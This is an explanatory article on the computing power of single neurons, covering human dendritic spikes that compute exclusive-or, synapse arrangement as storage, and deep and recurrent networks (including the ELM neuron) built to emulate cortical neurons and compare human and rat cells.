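When Gidon and colleagues injected enough current far out on the dendrite, the dendrite often produced its own spikes. Of 39 cells with such spikes, 27 fired them repeatedly and 12 only once, at the start of the current. The spikes were on average about 44 millivolts high and 4.4 milliseconds wide. A toxin that blocks sodium channels did not stop them in four cells, while cadmium, which blocks calcium channels, abolished them in five. In 17 of 37 cells the dendritic spike triggered only a single spike at the cell body, whereas calcium spikes in layer 5 cells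 trigger bursts. In the other 20 it stayed in the dendrite.

The human dendritic spikes were tallest when the current only just reached the threshold, and they shrank as the current increased. The researchers fitted an exponential curve to recordings from 12 dendrites and found that increasing the current by 0.39 times the threshold cut the height to 37%. By contrast, NMDA spikes and the calcium spikes of layer 5 grow with the strength of the stimulus, and an ordinary spike in the cell body has nearly the same height whatever the stimulus.

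This also affected the output of some cells. Of 12 cells whose repeated dendritic spikes affected the cell body, 4 fired less at the cell body when the dendritic current increased. One fired at 260 and 275 picoamperes but not at lower or higher currents. When the researchers injected current into the cell body instead, stronger current made the same cells fire more.

All the tissue came from people with a brain disease, and the 27 patients with epilepsy had all recently taken drugs for it. Four cells from the three tumour patients produced the same spikes, so epilepsy is unlikely to be the cause. In a news item from the neuroscience centre ECN Berlin, Matthew Larkum, who led the study, said that almost nothing is known about these dendrites in other species, or about how they work when the whole brain is active.

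### From the response curve to exclusive-or

The recorded curve is enough to work out what a dendrite of this kind would do with two inputs. Measure current in multiples of the threshold, so that a current of 1 just triggers a spike. The height of the spike, as a fraction of its maximum, is then

height = 0 if I < 1, and e^(−(I − 1)/0.39) if I ≥ 1

Suppose that inputs X and Y each supply a current of 1. Either alone produces a spike of full height. Both together supply 2, and e^(−1/0.39) is 0.08, so the spike almost disappears. If a spike of at least half the full height counts as 1 and anything smaller as 0, the dendrite has computed exclusive-or. The result depends on how strong the inputs are:

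| Current from each input | Height with one input | Height with both | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | "X and Y" |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.21 | always 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | exclusive-or |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | exclusive-or |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.01 | always 0 |

On this calculation, the dendrite can compute exclusive-or only if each input is between 1 and about 1.27 times the threshold. The brain would have to keep its signals in that range, or adjust them with inhibition, for the computation to be reliable.

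Gidon and colleagues found the exclusive-or result in a compartmental model of one neuron, not by testing two inputs on a living dendrite. Their recordings, which used current from a single electrode, established the curve. They gave the model two pathways of 25 excitatory synapses each, close together on the apical dendrite. Either pathway alone triggered a dendritic spike, and both together produced a much smaller one. But the spike in this model was a current that the researchers inserted at one point, and they made its height fall as the voltage rose to match the recordings. The simulation therefore shows that exclusive-or follows from the curve if synaptic inputs combine as injected currents do. In a separate model of a piece of dendrite, they reproduced the shrinking spikes with known kinds of calcium and potassium channel, which makes the curve physically plausible.

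The effect on the cell's output was weaker. In another simulation, with the spike site closer to the cell body and 35 synapses per pathway, the cell fired 1.7 spikes a second with one pathway active and 0.54 with both, whereas strict exclusive-or requires the cell not to fire when both are active. Inhibiting the far part of the dendrite raised the rate back to 1.5, because it reduced the excess depolarisation that had been shrinking the dendritic spikes.

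Li, Sun and Zang (2026) did silence the cell body in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*. They added the same artificial spike current to models of three human neurons and activated the synapses at random times. Activating one pathway made the cell fire. Activating two together held the dendrite at a high voltage that prevented further spikes, and the high voltage spread to the cell body and silenced it too. The cell fired for one pathway and stayed silent for two in at least 18 of 20 runs with different random inputs, whether the synapses were close together or far apart.

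When all the synapses in a pathway were active at once, the effect failed because the depolarisation faded too quickly to block anything. For the output of the whole cell, Li and colleagues report inputs of 10 and 40 signals a second at each synapse, far above the average of one a second that Beniaguev used to imitate a living animal. They say the complete exclusive-or response is still a model prediction that experiments on real neurons would have to confirm. Because their spike current came from Gidon and colleagues, their results test what follows from the curve but are not independent evidence for it.

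### Simpler ways to compute the same functions

A neuron can compute linearly non-separable functions without special calcium channels, or any active channels, in its dendrites. Romain Cazé, Mark Humphries and Boris Gutkin showed this in *Passive dendrites enable single neurons to compute linearly non-separable functions* (2013), using branches whose only nonlinearity is saturation.

The same four inputs can be rearranged so that red and square share one branch and green and circle share the other. If each branch saturates so completely that two active inputs have no more effect than one, and the cell fires only when both branches are active, then it fires for a red circle or a green square but not for a red square or a green circle, which each activate only one branch. The earlier arrangement produced the same responses with NMDA spikes, but it put the inputs for each preferred combination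 on the same branch. Passive branches with only excitatory inputs still cannot compute exclusive-or, because an extra excitatory input can never reduce their response.

Artificial networks can also compute exclusive-or, since two rectifier units in a hidden layer are enough. Whether a single unit can do so depends on the choice of f. Threshold functions and rectifiers never fall as their input rises, so a single unit that uses them cannot compute exclusive-or. A unit with both weights equal to 1, no bias and f(u) = 1 − (u − 1)² can, because it outputs 0, 1 and 0 for zero, one and two active inputs. The human dendrite, whose response rises and then falls, resembles a unit of this kind. Engineers could build networks from such units, so the recordings show a limit of only the standard artificial unit, not a larger class of machine.

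It is unclear whether neurons gain much from having the function inside one dendrite. If a neuron could already solve the problem with two dendrites, Poirazi asked in Quanta Magazine, "why would the system go to all the trouble" of having more complicated units inside it? One possible answer is that a neuron with more powerful parts can learn or store more.

### How much a branching neuron could store

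In a point neuron, learning can change only how strongly each input acts. In a neuron with nonlinear branches, the output also depends on which inputs share a branch, so the arrangement of synapses can hold information too.

Suppose 16 axons each make one synapse on a neuron with four branches, each branch has room for four synapses, and all the synapses are equally strong. There are 2,627,625 ways to divide the axons among the branches. A point neuron would respond the same way under every arrangement. But if a branch spikes only when all four of its inputs are active, and one branch spike makes the cell fire, then each arrangement makes the cell respond to a different set of patterns. The choice of arrangement can therefore store about 21 bits.

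Poirazi and Mel made the comparison for more realistic neurons in 2001. Makarov and colleagues report that nonlinear dendrites together with structural plasticity, the growth and removal of synapses, raised a model neuron's storage capacity by an order of magnitude. This increase requires the rewiring. Moldwin and Segev's detailed model neuron could change the strengths of its synapses but not move them to other branches, and it did no better than a point neuron.

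There is some indirect evidence that living brains use rewiring in this way. Makarov and colleagues describe mice that lack the gene CCR5. The dendritic spines of these mice appear and disappear faster than normal, and the mice learn to associate a place with danger much faster than other mice. The researchers think this is probably because the mice form stable clusters of synapses more easily, but the missing gene could affect learning in other ways.

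Human neurons may have more room for such storage than rat neurons. In *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, Guy Eyal and colleagues counted how many electrically separate NMDA spikes a model neuron could produce at once without firing a spike in its axon. Shapira and colleagues report the results as about 25 for a human layer 2/3 neuron and 14 for its rat counterpart. They attribute the difference to the human cell's longer dendrites and larger number of branches, especially the side branches of the apical dendrite.

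With Poirazi and Mel's method, these counts and the numbers of synapses give the human neuron about ten times the storage capacity of a rodent one. The human cell has only 1.8 times as many compartments. At a fixed number of synapses, capacity in this kind of calculation grows more slowly than the number of compartments, so most of the tenfold difference must come from the human cell's extra synapses. The estimate is an upper limit on what the wiring could encode, not a measurement of what a neuron has learned. Inhibition changes the number and size of the compartments from moment to moment, and Shapira and colleagues note that it is uncertain whether all human neurons produce NMDA spikes.

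## The deep network that emulates one cortical neuron

The two-layer formula predicts how fast a neuron fires, but not when each spike comes. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (*Neuron*, 2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London asked how large an artificial network must be to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether a cortical neuron fires, given the same synaptic input. Beniaguev said in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) that he had expected three or four layers to be enough.

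### Two hundred hours of random input

The three researchers simulated Hay and colleagues' biophysical model of a rat layer 5 cell as 639 compartments. They placed one excitatory synapse, with AMPA and NMDA receptors, and one inhibitory synapse on each compartment. Each synapse received input at a rate proportional to the length of its compartment, so it represented all the synapses of its kind on that stretch of dendrite.

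Each synapse received input at random times, and its chance of being active in any given millisecond depended only on its current rate, which rose and fell. For every six-second run, the researchers drew new values for how often the rates changed, from every 10 milliseconds to every second, so that the training data would cover many kinds of activity. They simulated about 120,000 runs, or more than 200 hours in total.

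They then cut time into bins of 1 millisecond. A spike lasts about that long, so a bin holds either one spike or none, and a string of ones and zeros can describe a train of spikes. The input becomes a table with 1,278 rows, one for each synapse, and a column for each millisecond. The artificial network reads the most recent columns and predicts, for the present millisecond, the probability that the neuron fires and the voltage at its cell body.

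Training reduced a combined error in predicting spikes and voltage. The spike error was the logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When the cell fires in a bin, the penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, if the network gave a spike a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The voltage error was the squared difference between the predicted and simulated values. Voltage is probably a useful second target because the cell is silent in 999 bins out of 1,000, and the voltage in those bins still shows how close it came to firing. The researchers calculated all the reported scores on simulations they had kept out of training.

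### A network that reads the recent past

Most of the networks that matched the full cell were temporally convolutional networks. Their basic element is a filter, a set of weights that covers every input over a short stretch of time. The same filter slides along the input one millisecond at a time and produces an output at each step.

Suppose a filter covers only one synapse, with a weight of 1.0 for an input arriving now, 0.5 for one that arrived a millisecond ago and 0.2 for one that arrived two milliseconds ago. If the synapse is active in the first and third of five one-millisecond bins, the filter's outputs are 1.0, 0.5, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.2. The third output is the highest because it adds 1.0 for the new input to 0.2 for the earlier one. In the real network, each first-layer filter has weights for all 1,278 synapses, and its weighted sum then passes through a fixed nonlinear function, as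 in any artificial unit.

The output of one filter over time is called a channel, and the number of channels is the width of the layer. A layer with 128 channels applies 128 different filters to the same input. The next layer applies its own filters to short stretches of those 128 channels, so each added layer extends the span of input that affects the network's output. If the filters in the first layer cover 33 milliseconds and those in six later layers cover 21 each, every later layer adds 20 milliseconds, and the output depends on 33 + 6 × 20 = 153 milliseconds of input.

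Beniaguev, Segev and London found that dividing the total history among the layers in different ways made little difference. In a simpler design, which they called a fully connected network, every filter after the first layer covers only one millisecond, so the first layer covers the whole history and the later layers only combine its results.

### How to read the scores

For each bin, the network outputs the probability of a spike. Researchers turn these probabilities into predicted spikes by choosing a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real spikes but also wrongly flags more silent bins. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of real spikes caught against the share of silent bins wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the chance that the network gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen bin with a spike than to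 a randomly chosen silent bin. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

The researchers' 99% target, which Quanta Magazine described as accuracy at the millisecond level, is an AUC. Ordinary accuracy would be useless here, because a program that never predicted a spike would be right in 99.9% of bins but have an AUC of 0.5.

An AUC of 0.99 is also further from perfect than it sounds, because there are so many silent bins. To produce a spike train, the researchers set the threshold so that the network wrongly predicted spikes in 0.2% of silent bins. This gives about two false alarms a second, for a cell that fires about once a second. Some of these false alarms are real spikes predicted at slightly the wrong time. A spike predicted a millisecond late counts as both a false alarm and a missed spike, although it is a good prediction for most purposes.

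To allow for this, the researchers also compared the timing of the predicted and real spike trains. Predicted spikes clustered around the real ones with a standard deviation of 3.1 milliseconds for the best seven-layer network and 7.7 milliseconds for the best one-layer network. "Millisecond precision" therefore describes the width of the bins, and the typical timing error is a few times larger.

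### One unit, 128 units, seven layers

The researchers first tried the method on a neuron they understood. They simulated 7,200 seconds of an integrate-and-fire neuron with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses, then trained a network with a single hidden unit to predict its spikes from the preceding 80 milliseconds of input. The network achieved an AUC of 0.9973.

One unit is enough because an integrate-and-fire neuron's voltage is a weighted sum of its past inputs. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, an input from k milliseconds ago contributes e^(−k/20) of its original size, which is less than 2% after 80 milliseconds. A filter whose weights fade at the same rate calculates the same sum, and training found such a filter. Its weights were positive for the 80 excitatory synapses and negative for the 20 inhibitory ones, although the synapses were not labelled in the data. The researchers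 could also work out the neuron's time constant from the weights.

The same network explained only 79.8% of the variation in voltage. Part of the unexplained variation may come from the reset after each spike, which removes the effect of earlier inputs, while a weighted sum of past inputs still includes them.

The cortical cell was much harder. A long search through fully connected networks, including deep and wide ones, did not produce a good fit. The first network that worked was a temporally convolutional network with seven hidden layers, 128 channels per layer and 153 milliseconds of history. Its AUC was 0.9911, and it explained 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts.

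To find out where the difficulty came from, the researchers removed the NMDA currents, leaving excitatory synapses to work through AMPA receptors only. NMDA currents grow as the membrane depolarises, so neighbouring synapses reinforce one another. Removing them would have made the cell fire less, so the researchers raised the input rates until it again fired about once a second. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units and 43 milliseconds of history was then enough for an AUC of 0.9913. A network of that size reached only 0.9769 on the cell with its NMDA currents.

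| Simulated neuron | Network | History | AUC | Voltage variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 hidden layer, 1 unit | 80 ms | 0.9973 | 79.8% |
| Layer 5 cell, AMPA only | 1 hidden layer, 128 units | 43 ms | 0.9913 | 95.0% |
| Layer 5 cell, AMPA and NMDA | 7 hidden layers, 128 channels each | 153 ms | 0.9911 | 94.6% |

The cell without NMDA currents still had its full branching shape and all the other channels in its dendrites, including the calcium channels that produce spikes near the tuft. With these features, a single unit could not reproduce the cell's output, but a deep network was not necessary. The longer input history needed to emulate the full cell also fits the NMDA explanation. In this model, the decay time constant is 3 milliseconds for the AMPA current and 70 milliseconds for the NMDA current, so about 11% of an NMDA current remains after 153 milliseconds.

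The first-layer weights of each network give some idea of what changed. Without NMDA currents, the weights for synapses on the apical tuft were close to zero in every filter, so tuft input was almost no help in predicting when the cell would fire, even though the cell occasionally produced calcium spikes. With NMDA currents, some filters responded strongly to the tuft and hardly at all to the basal dendrites. Filters for the tuft also tended to cover a longer period, which suggests that the exact timing of tuft input affects the output less than the timing of input near the cell body.

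*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020), a preprint of the same study, includes a test that the published paper does not. It removed both the NMDA currents and the SK channels at the cell body, which are potassium channels that open in response to calcium and restrain firing after a spike. Both small and large networks then fitted the cell even better. One possible reason is that SK channels make the cell's behaviour depend on its own recent spikes, which the network has to infer from the input.

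### The cutoff and the 137 networks

The 2020 preprint stated that the full cell required seven layers. Before publication, the researchers found other networks that did about as well, and they changed the claim to five to eight layers.

To get that range, the researchers counted a network as a match if its AUC was at least 0.9910. Both layer 5 fits in the table narrowly pass this cutoff. They trained 137 networks that differed in depth, width and length of history, and looked for the smallest ones that passed. Of these, 62 were trained on the cell with only AMPA receptors and 75 on the full cell. For the full cell, no network with fewer than five layers passed. Much smaller networks passed for the AMPA-only cell, which lacks NMDA currents, and one with four layers of 64 channels reached an AUC of 0.9959, higher than any network they reported for the full cell.

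The range depends on the cutoff. The best three-layer network for the full cell scored 0.9893 and the best five-layer network 0.9913, so with a cutoff of 0.9890 the answer would have been three layers or fewer. The researchers acknowledge that the exact numbers would change with the cutoff, but say the difference between cells with and without NMDA currents would remain. The evidence for that difference is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of layers.

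Chance in the training also leaves some doubt, because two runs of the same network from different starting weights can end with slightly different scores. The researchers did not repeat the runs because each network took between 2 and 14 days to train, and the whole study took about 3.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor. A network that narrowly missed the cutoff might have passed on another attempt.

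### Where on the tree the complexity arises

The NMDA result did not show whether the receptors are enough by themselves or also need a branching dendrite. The researchers tested this by comparing stimulation of four regions, each contained in the one before: the whole dendritic tree, the tree without the apical tuft, the basal dendrites, and only the parts of the basal dendrites near the cell body.

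For these tests they reversed the procedure, training networks of fixed sizes (one, two, three or seven layers) for about a day each and comparing how well the same network predicted the cell in each condition. A lower score means a harder function. The three-layer network did better each time the region was reduced, and leaving out the tuft made a large difference.

Another comparison used three sets of basal dendrites with nearly the same total length: the stretches far from the cell body, those near it, and a single subtree. Each set received AMPA receptors alone in one test and both AMPA and NMDA receptors in another. The neuron's responses to inputs far from the cell body were harder to predict in both tests, and NMDA receptors made them harder still. Adding NMDA receptors to the stretches near the cell body made almost no difference.

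That result agrees with Branco and Häusser's recordings, in which inputs near the cell body added almost linearly. An NMDA receptor contributes to the cell's complexity only if it sits on a stretch of dendrite that is electrically separate enough to depolarise locally.

The strength of the NMDA receptors mattered too. The researchers varied the maximum NMDA conductance at each synapse from zero to 0.8 nanosiemens in steps of 0.2, while keeping the AMPA conductance at 0.4. Even the first step made the cell clearly harder to predict, and each further step had a smaller effect.

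### One branch and four units

A whole cell is too complicated for anyone to understand from the weights of a seven-layer network, so the researchers also emulated a single branch. They took the model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron from the mouse visual cortex that Branco, Clark and Häusser had used in their experiments on the order of inputs, and activated nine excitatory synapses at random along one basal dendrite. A network with one hidden layer of four units was enough to predict the voltage at the cell body.

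The four filters are simple enough to describe:

- One adds up recent input close to the cell body.
- Another adds up recent input at the far end of the branch.
- A third responds most when activity moves along the branch towards the cell body.
- The last combines a long build-up of activity at the far end with precisely timed input near the cell body.

The two-layer formula uses one hidden unit per branch, but this branch needed four. When the timing of each input matters, a branch has to detect several things.

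The network also made accurate predictions for input unlike any it had been trained on. Branco and colleagues had activated synapses in a fixed rhythm, which random input almost never produces. The researchers simulated this by activating each of the nine synapses once, 5 milliseconds apart, in many different orders, and compared the highest voltage at the cell body with the network's prediction. The correlation was 0.99. An index proposed by Branco and colleagues, which scores a sequence by how consistently it runs in one direction, had a correlation of 0.86 with the simulated voltage.

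### Clustered and synchronous input

Random input scattered evenly over the dendrites is unlikely to trigger NMDA spikes, which need several neighbouring synapses to be active together. A network trained on such input might therefore predict the cell's behaviour accurately only when the cell's strongest nonlinearities are mostly inactive.

Beniaguev, Segev and London tested this by running the trained networks, without further training, on input that differed from the training data in three ways. They had grouped the tree's compartments into 64 clusters whose voltages tended to move together, and in some runs they activated only up to 30% of the clusters. In some runs they made the input rates at all synapses rise and fall together, with a period between 15 and 300 milliseconds. In some they switched off inhibition. The table gives the scores of the best network at each depth on ordinary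 held-out input, and the average over all eight combinations of the three changes, including no change.

| Hidden layers | AUC, ordinary input | Voltage explained, ordinary input | AUC, altered input | Voltage explained, altered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9791 | 91.9% | 0.8786 | 56.7% |
| 2 | 0.9877 | 94.3% | 0.9364 | 75.3% |
| 3 | 0.9893 | 94.4% | 0.9687 | 87.4% |
| 5 | 0.9913 | 95.2% | 0.9651 | 90.1% |
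| 7 | 0.9917 | 95.3% | 0.9814 | 94.2% |

On ordinary input, the best one-layer network explained almost as much of the voltage as the best seven-layer one. On altered input, it explained little more than half, while the seven-layer network lost only about one percentage point. This gap is stronger evidence that depth matters than the differences of a few thousandths in the original AUC scores, because it suggests that the shallow networks had learned an approximation that holds only for the kind of input they trained on. However, the five-layer network's AUC on altered input was slightly lower than the three-layer network's.

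The altered input is still artificial. It includes the kind of clustering and synchrony that produces NMDA spikes, but the researchers chose the patterns without knowing what input a layer 5 cell receives in a behaving animal.

### Speed and a possible use

Once trained, the seven-layer network ran about 2,000 times faster than the biophysical simulation it imitates. This is partly because the network calculates only what it needs to predict the output, while the simulation follows the voltage everywhere in the dendritic tree. The network also runs on graphics processors, which are designed for such calculations. The figure is only a rough guide, because the researchers did not systematically compare the two across different machines, neuron models or kinds of input. They suggest that such networks could replace the detailed equations in simulations of large brain circuits.

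The network also makes it easier to work backwards from a desired output. Its operations are smooth, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any input would affect the prediction, as backpropagation requires. The researchers propose to train the network on a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and then transfer the solution to the biophysical model by placing synapses where the network's weights indicate. In his thesis, Beniaguev describes a first attempt to make a neuron compute exclusive-or this way, and some of the technical difficulties he encountered. If the approach works, it would show what a single neuron can compute, whereas the emulation shows only how hard it is to predict the neuron's responses to random input.

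### Where the figure of 1,000 units comes from

Popular accounts of the study often state that one cortical neuron equals about 1,000 artificial ones. Quanta Magazine reports that most of the successful networks came to about that many. The arithmetic for the seven-layer network is

7 layers × 128 channels = 896 units

*A deep network worth of computations hiding inside a single neuron*, a summary from ELSC, the Hebrew University brain research centre where the three researchers worked, gives a range of 600 to 900 units. Five layers of 128 channels would make 640 units, close to the lower figure. The paper's abstract gives the number of layers but not the number of units.

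Each channel counts as one unit in this arithmetic, although the network applies its filter anew every millisecond. With the filter lengths from the earlier example, each unit in the first layer has a weight for each of 1,278 synapses in each of 33 milliseconds, or 42,174 weights. The first layer then has about 5.4 million weights and the whole network about 7.5 million. A count of 1,000 units is a poor measure of how much calculation the emulation involves, because an artificial unit can have any number of inputs.

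The result also doesn't show that a neuron is 1,000 times as complex as an artificial unit. London told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between a network's depth and its complexity is not obvious, so there is no way to say how much more complex five layers are than four. He added that a network with a single, enormously wide layer might also work, though it would probably need far more data and training time. "We're not sure that between five and eight is really the final number," he said.

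### What the researchers concluded

Beniaguev, Segev and London concluded that a single cortical neuron is a sophisticated computing device, and that the brain's networks are therefore deeper than they appear from their wiring. If each neuron is equivalent to five layers, a signal that passes through ten neurons in a row has gone through the equivalent of 50 layers. Timothy Lillicrap of the AI company DeepMind similarly suggested in Quanta Magazine that an image-recognition network of 50 layers may correspond to only ten biological neurons.

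The researchers note a limit to this comparison. Training an ordinary deep network can change the weights in every layer, but learning in a neuron mainly changes the synapses, which correspond to the emulating network's input layer. The weights in the later layers describe fixed properties of the cell type. Some other changes, such as a branch becoming more excitable after use, might act on these layers too, but learning in the brain could not adjust most of the network's millions of weights one by one.

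Segev told Quanta Magazine that AI engineers should replace each simple unit in their networks with a small deep network that represents a neuron. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, considered it an open question whether that would bring any computational advantage.

The researchers also suggested that the size of the emulating network could be an index for comparing neurons, for example pyramidal cells with cells of the cerebellum, or a mouse neuron with a human one. They cautioned that the size they found is an upper bound, because their training might have missed a smaller network that does equally well. They had tried only fully connected and temporally convolutional networks, and they expected a wider search to find more compact models. They released their simulated data so that others could look for them.

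They argued, however, that the bound might be fairly tight. Their method had found a one-unit network for the integrate-and-fire neuron, so it should also have found a simple network for the cortical cell if the cell's behaviour were simple. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the integrate-and-fire neuron calculates a fading weighted sum, which is also what one unit of the network calculates. The test therefore shows only that the method finds a small network when the neuron and the network work in the same way. The cortical cell could still have a compact description in other terms. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) later reported a model with components that resemble a neuron's own, which matched a detailed simulation of a layer 5 cell using a few thousand parameters instead of millions.

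## What the size of the emulating network measures

The size of a deep network that reproduces a neuron depends on the neuron, but also on the elements from which researchers build the network, the accuracy they demand, the input they give the cell and the success of the training. Changing the elements alone cut the number of parameters, the weights and other values that training adjusts, by a factor of more than a thousand. Many accounts of the 2021 study nevertheless define a neuron's complexity by the size of this network, which works only if the size is a property of the neuron, like its number of synapses.

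### A unit with memory

A temporal convolutional network has no memory of its own, so it has to infer the cell's current state from the last 153 milliseconds of input. A neuron retains traces of its past in the voltage of each stretch of dendrite, the state of its channels and the concentration of calcium inside it. Aaron Spieler and colleagues suspected that this mismatch might explain why the 2021 network needed millions of parameters. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* they built a model, the ELM neuron, around a small number of slowly fading memories.

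The model goes through four steps in every millisecond:

1. Each synapse has a trace, which jumps when an input arrives and then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds.
2. A small network with one hidden layer reads all the traces and the current values of the memory units, and calculates a proposed change for each memory unit.
3. Each memory unit loses a little of its old value and adds the proposed change.
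4. Weighted sums of the memory units give the probability of a spike and the voltage at the cell body.

The third step follows the formula

m(t) = κ · m(t − 1) + λ(1 − κ) · Δm(t), with κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

where m is the value of the memory unit, Δm the proposed change, Δt the time step, τ the unit's time constant and λ a scaling factor, which Spieler and colleagues set to 10. For a time constant of 25 milliseconds and a step of 1 millisecond, κ is 0.96. A proposed change of 1 then raises the memory by 0.39. If no further changes follow, 0.14 of this remains after 25 milliseconds and less than 0.01 after 100. A unit with a time constant of 100 milliseconds would still hold 37% of its change at that point. Training adjusts the time constants along with the weights.

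With 20 memory units and 40 hidden units, the ELM neuron has about 53,000 parameters, of which 51,120 are weights connecting 1,278 synapses to the hidden units. The branch version has only 8,104 parameters because it first sums the traces of neighbouring synapses, each with its own learned weight, into 45 branch totals. Connecting these totals to the hidden units takes 1,800 weights. The sums take another 4,500, since each branch has 100 synapses. The branches overlap, so most inputs reach three or four of them.

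Spieler and colleagues trained these models on the data that Beniaguev, Segev and London released, and used the same cutoff, an AUC of 0.991. They put the 2021 network at about 10 million parameters, more than the 7.5 million implied by the filter lengths in the earlier example.

| Model | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, seven layers (2021) | about 10 million | 0.9911 |
| Long short-term memory network | 266,000 | at least 0.991 |
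| ELM neuron | 53,000 | at least 0.991 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | at least 0.991 |
| ELM neuron with branches, smaller version | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| ELM neuron, one memory unit, no hidden layer | 1,286 | 0.9255 |
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | 0.9117 |

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is an older design for processing text and other sequences. Like the ELM neuron, it is recurrent, meaning that it uses its state from one time step as input to the next.

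### What happened to the layers

The ELM neuron has one hidden layer, while the 2021 network had seven. One is enough because the model reuses that layer every millisecond on memory values updated by earlier passes. Over 150 milliseconds, this amounts to 150 stacked layers that share one set of weights. A convolutional network keeps no state, so it needs separate layers to do the same kind of work.

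Five to eight layers is therefore the depth that one family of networks needed to emulate this cell. The estimate that a signal passing through ten neurons has gone through the equivalent of 50 layers depends on the same choice of network, and a recurrent emulator would give a different number.

Part of the original finding holds for both kinds of network, namely that the cell is far from a point neuron. The ELM neuron's performance dropped sharply when Spieler and colleagues removed its hidden layer. It also needed between 10 and 20 memory units, whereas an integrate-and-fire neuron has one.

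The branch version adds up the inputs on each branch linearly and applies a nonlinear function only to the totals, much as Poirazi and Mel's two-layer formula does. That was enough to match the cell, at least on scattered random input.

But the count of 8,104 parameters leaves out the information about the cell's anatomy that the researchers built into the model's design. The branch version works because neighbouring rows in the data usually belong to neighbouring synapses, and its performance fell when they scrambled the order. They also warn that the parameters do not correspond to particular channels or branches, so a small model does not explain how the cell works.

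### Accuracy, input and training

With a cutoff of 0.90, the integrate-and-fire neuron would pass as a model of the cortical cell, and the cell would count as simple. Spieler and colleagues suspect that their fitted integrate-and-fire model never reached its firing threshold. It could still score 0.91 because the AUC depends only on how a model ranks the bins. The right cutoff depends on the purpose, since predicting firing rates takes much less accuracy than replacing the cell in a circuit where the timing of each spike matters.

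The choice of inputs also matters. In *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, Dehghani (2026) compares measuring a neuron's complexity to measuring a coastline, whose length grows as the ruler gets shorter. His example is a neuron with two branches of three inputs each. It fires with a baseline probability of 0.06, and each branch with all three inputs active adds 0.40. A simple additive model given all six inputs captures 55% of the information they carry about the output. It captures 81% when given one variable per branch, and 99% when given a single variable at the cell body.

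The neuron is the same in all three cases. The coarser descriptions look simpler partly because they have lost information, so the additive model has less to fit. Dehghani concludes that a good fit at one scale does not identify the computation at a finer one. The 2021 emulation described the neuron at one particular scale, with 1,278 synapses and 1-millisecond bins.

Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the neuron. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022) trained five kinds of network on a single-compartment model neuron. Each network had to predict the next voltage from the previous 64 milliseconds of voltages and synaptic inputs, and then continue from its own predictions. While the neuron stayed below threshold, three of the five explained 97% or more of the variation in voltage.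 When it also fired spikes, four of the five explained less than 5%, because they had learned to predict the average.

Only a network that combined convolutional and LSTM layers succeeded. It had 1.95 million parameters and explained 78.9% of the variation, while a larger network with 2.47 million parameters failed. If the smallest successful network defined a neuron's complexity, this search would put a neuron without dendrites at about two million parameters. Beniaguev, Segev and London had emulated such a neuron with one unit, but on a different task, in which the network did not have to continue from its own predictions.

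### Human and rat neurons

A measure that depends on the network can still be used to compare cells if the network stays the same. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues did this in the 2024 preprint *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*. They built biophysical models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, three per species from each of cortical layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6, and trained the same three-layer convolutional network, with 128 units per layer, on each one. The worse the network predicted a cell's spikes, the more complex they judged the cell to be.

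They called their score the functional complexity index. The formula, which appears with the trained networks that they released on Hugging Face as *FCI neuron TCNs*, is

index = log₁₀(1000 · (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 · (1 − 0.9))

The index is half the base-10 logarithm of 1,000 × (1 − AUC), so an AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0 and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. One human cell from layer 2/3 had an AUC of 0.99277, which gives an index of 0.43. A rat cell from the same layer had an AUC of 0.99763, which gives 0.19.

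The journal *PNAS* published the study in July 2026 under a new title, *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*. The 24 published values average as follows:

| Cortical layer | Human | Rat |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| All | 0.38 | 0.22 |

The lowest human value, 0.31, is above the highest rat value, 0.25. The most complex cells are in layer 5 in rats and layer 2/3 in humans.

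Because the index is logarithmic, the difference between 0.22 and 0.38 means that the network's ranking error, 1 − AUC, was about twice as large for the human cells, not that a human neuron does 1.7 times as much computing. Aizenbud and colleagues say that the numbers are relative to the network they chose. A very powerful network would make all the cells look simple, and a very weak one would exaggerate the complexity of the simple ones. When they tried two-layer and seven-layer networks on some of the cells, the complexity ranking stayed almost the same.

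The differences within a species are less certain than the difference between species. The researchers trained each network three times from different starting weights and reported the lowest of the three values. For one rat cell in layer 5, the three runs gave 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31. That spread is wider than the average gap between layer 5 and layer 2/3 in rats.

To find the source of the species difference, Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell, human or rat, the same rat synapses. The gap shrank but did not disappear, so the shape of the human cells contributes to it. The total area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index and explained 74% of its variation. Four features together explained 88%. The researchers also report that 23 features explain all of it, but this is uninformative because a linear formula with 23 coefficients and a constant can fit any 24 values exactly.

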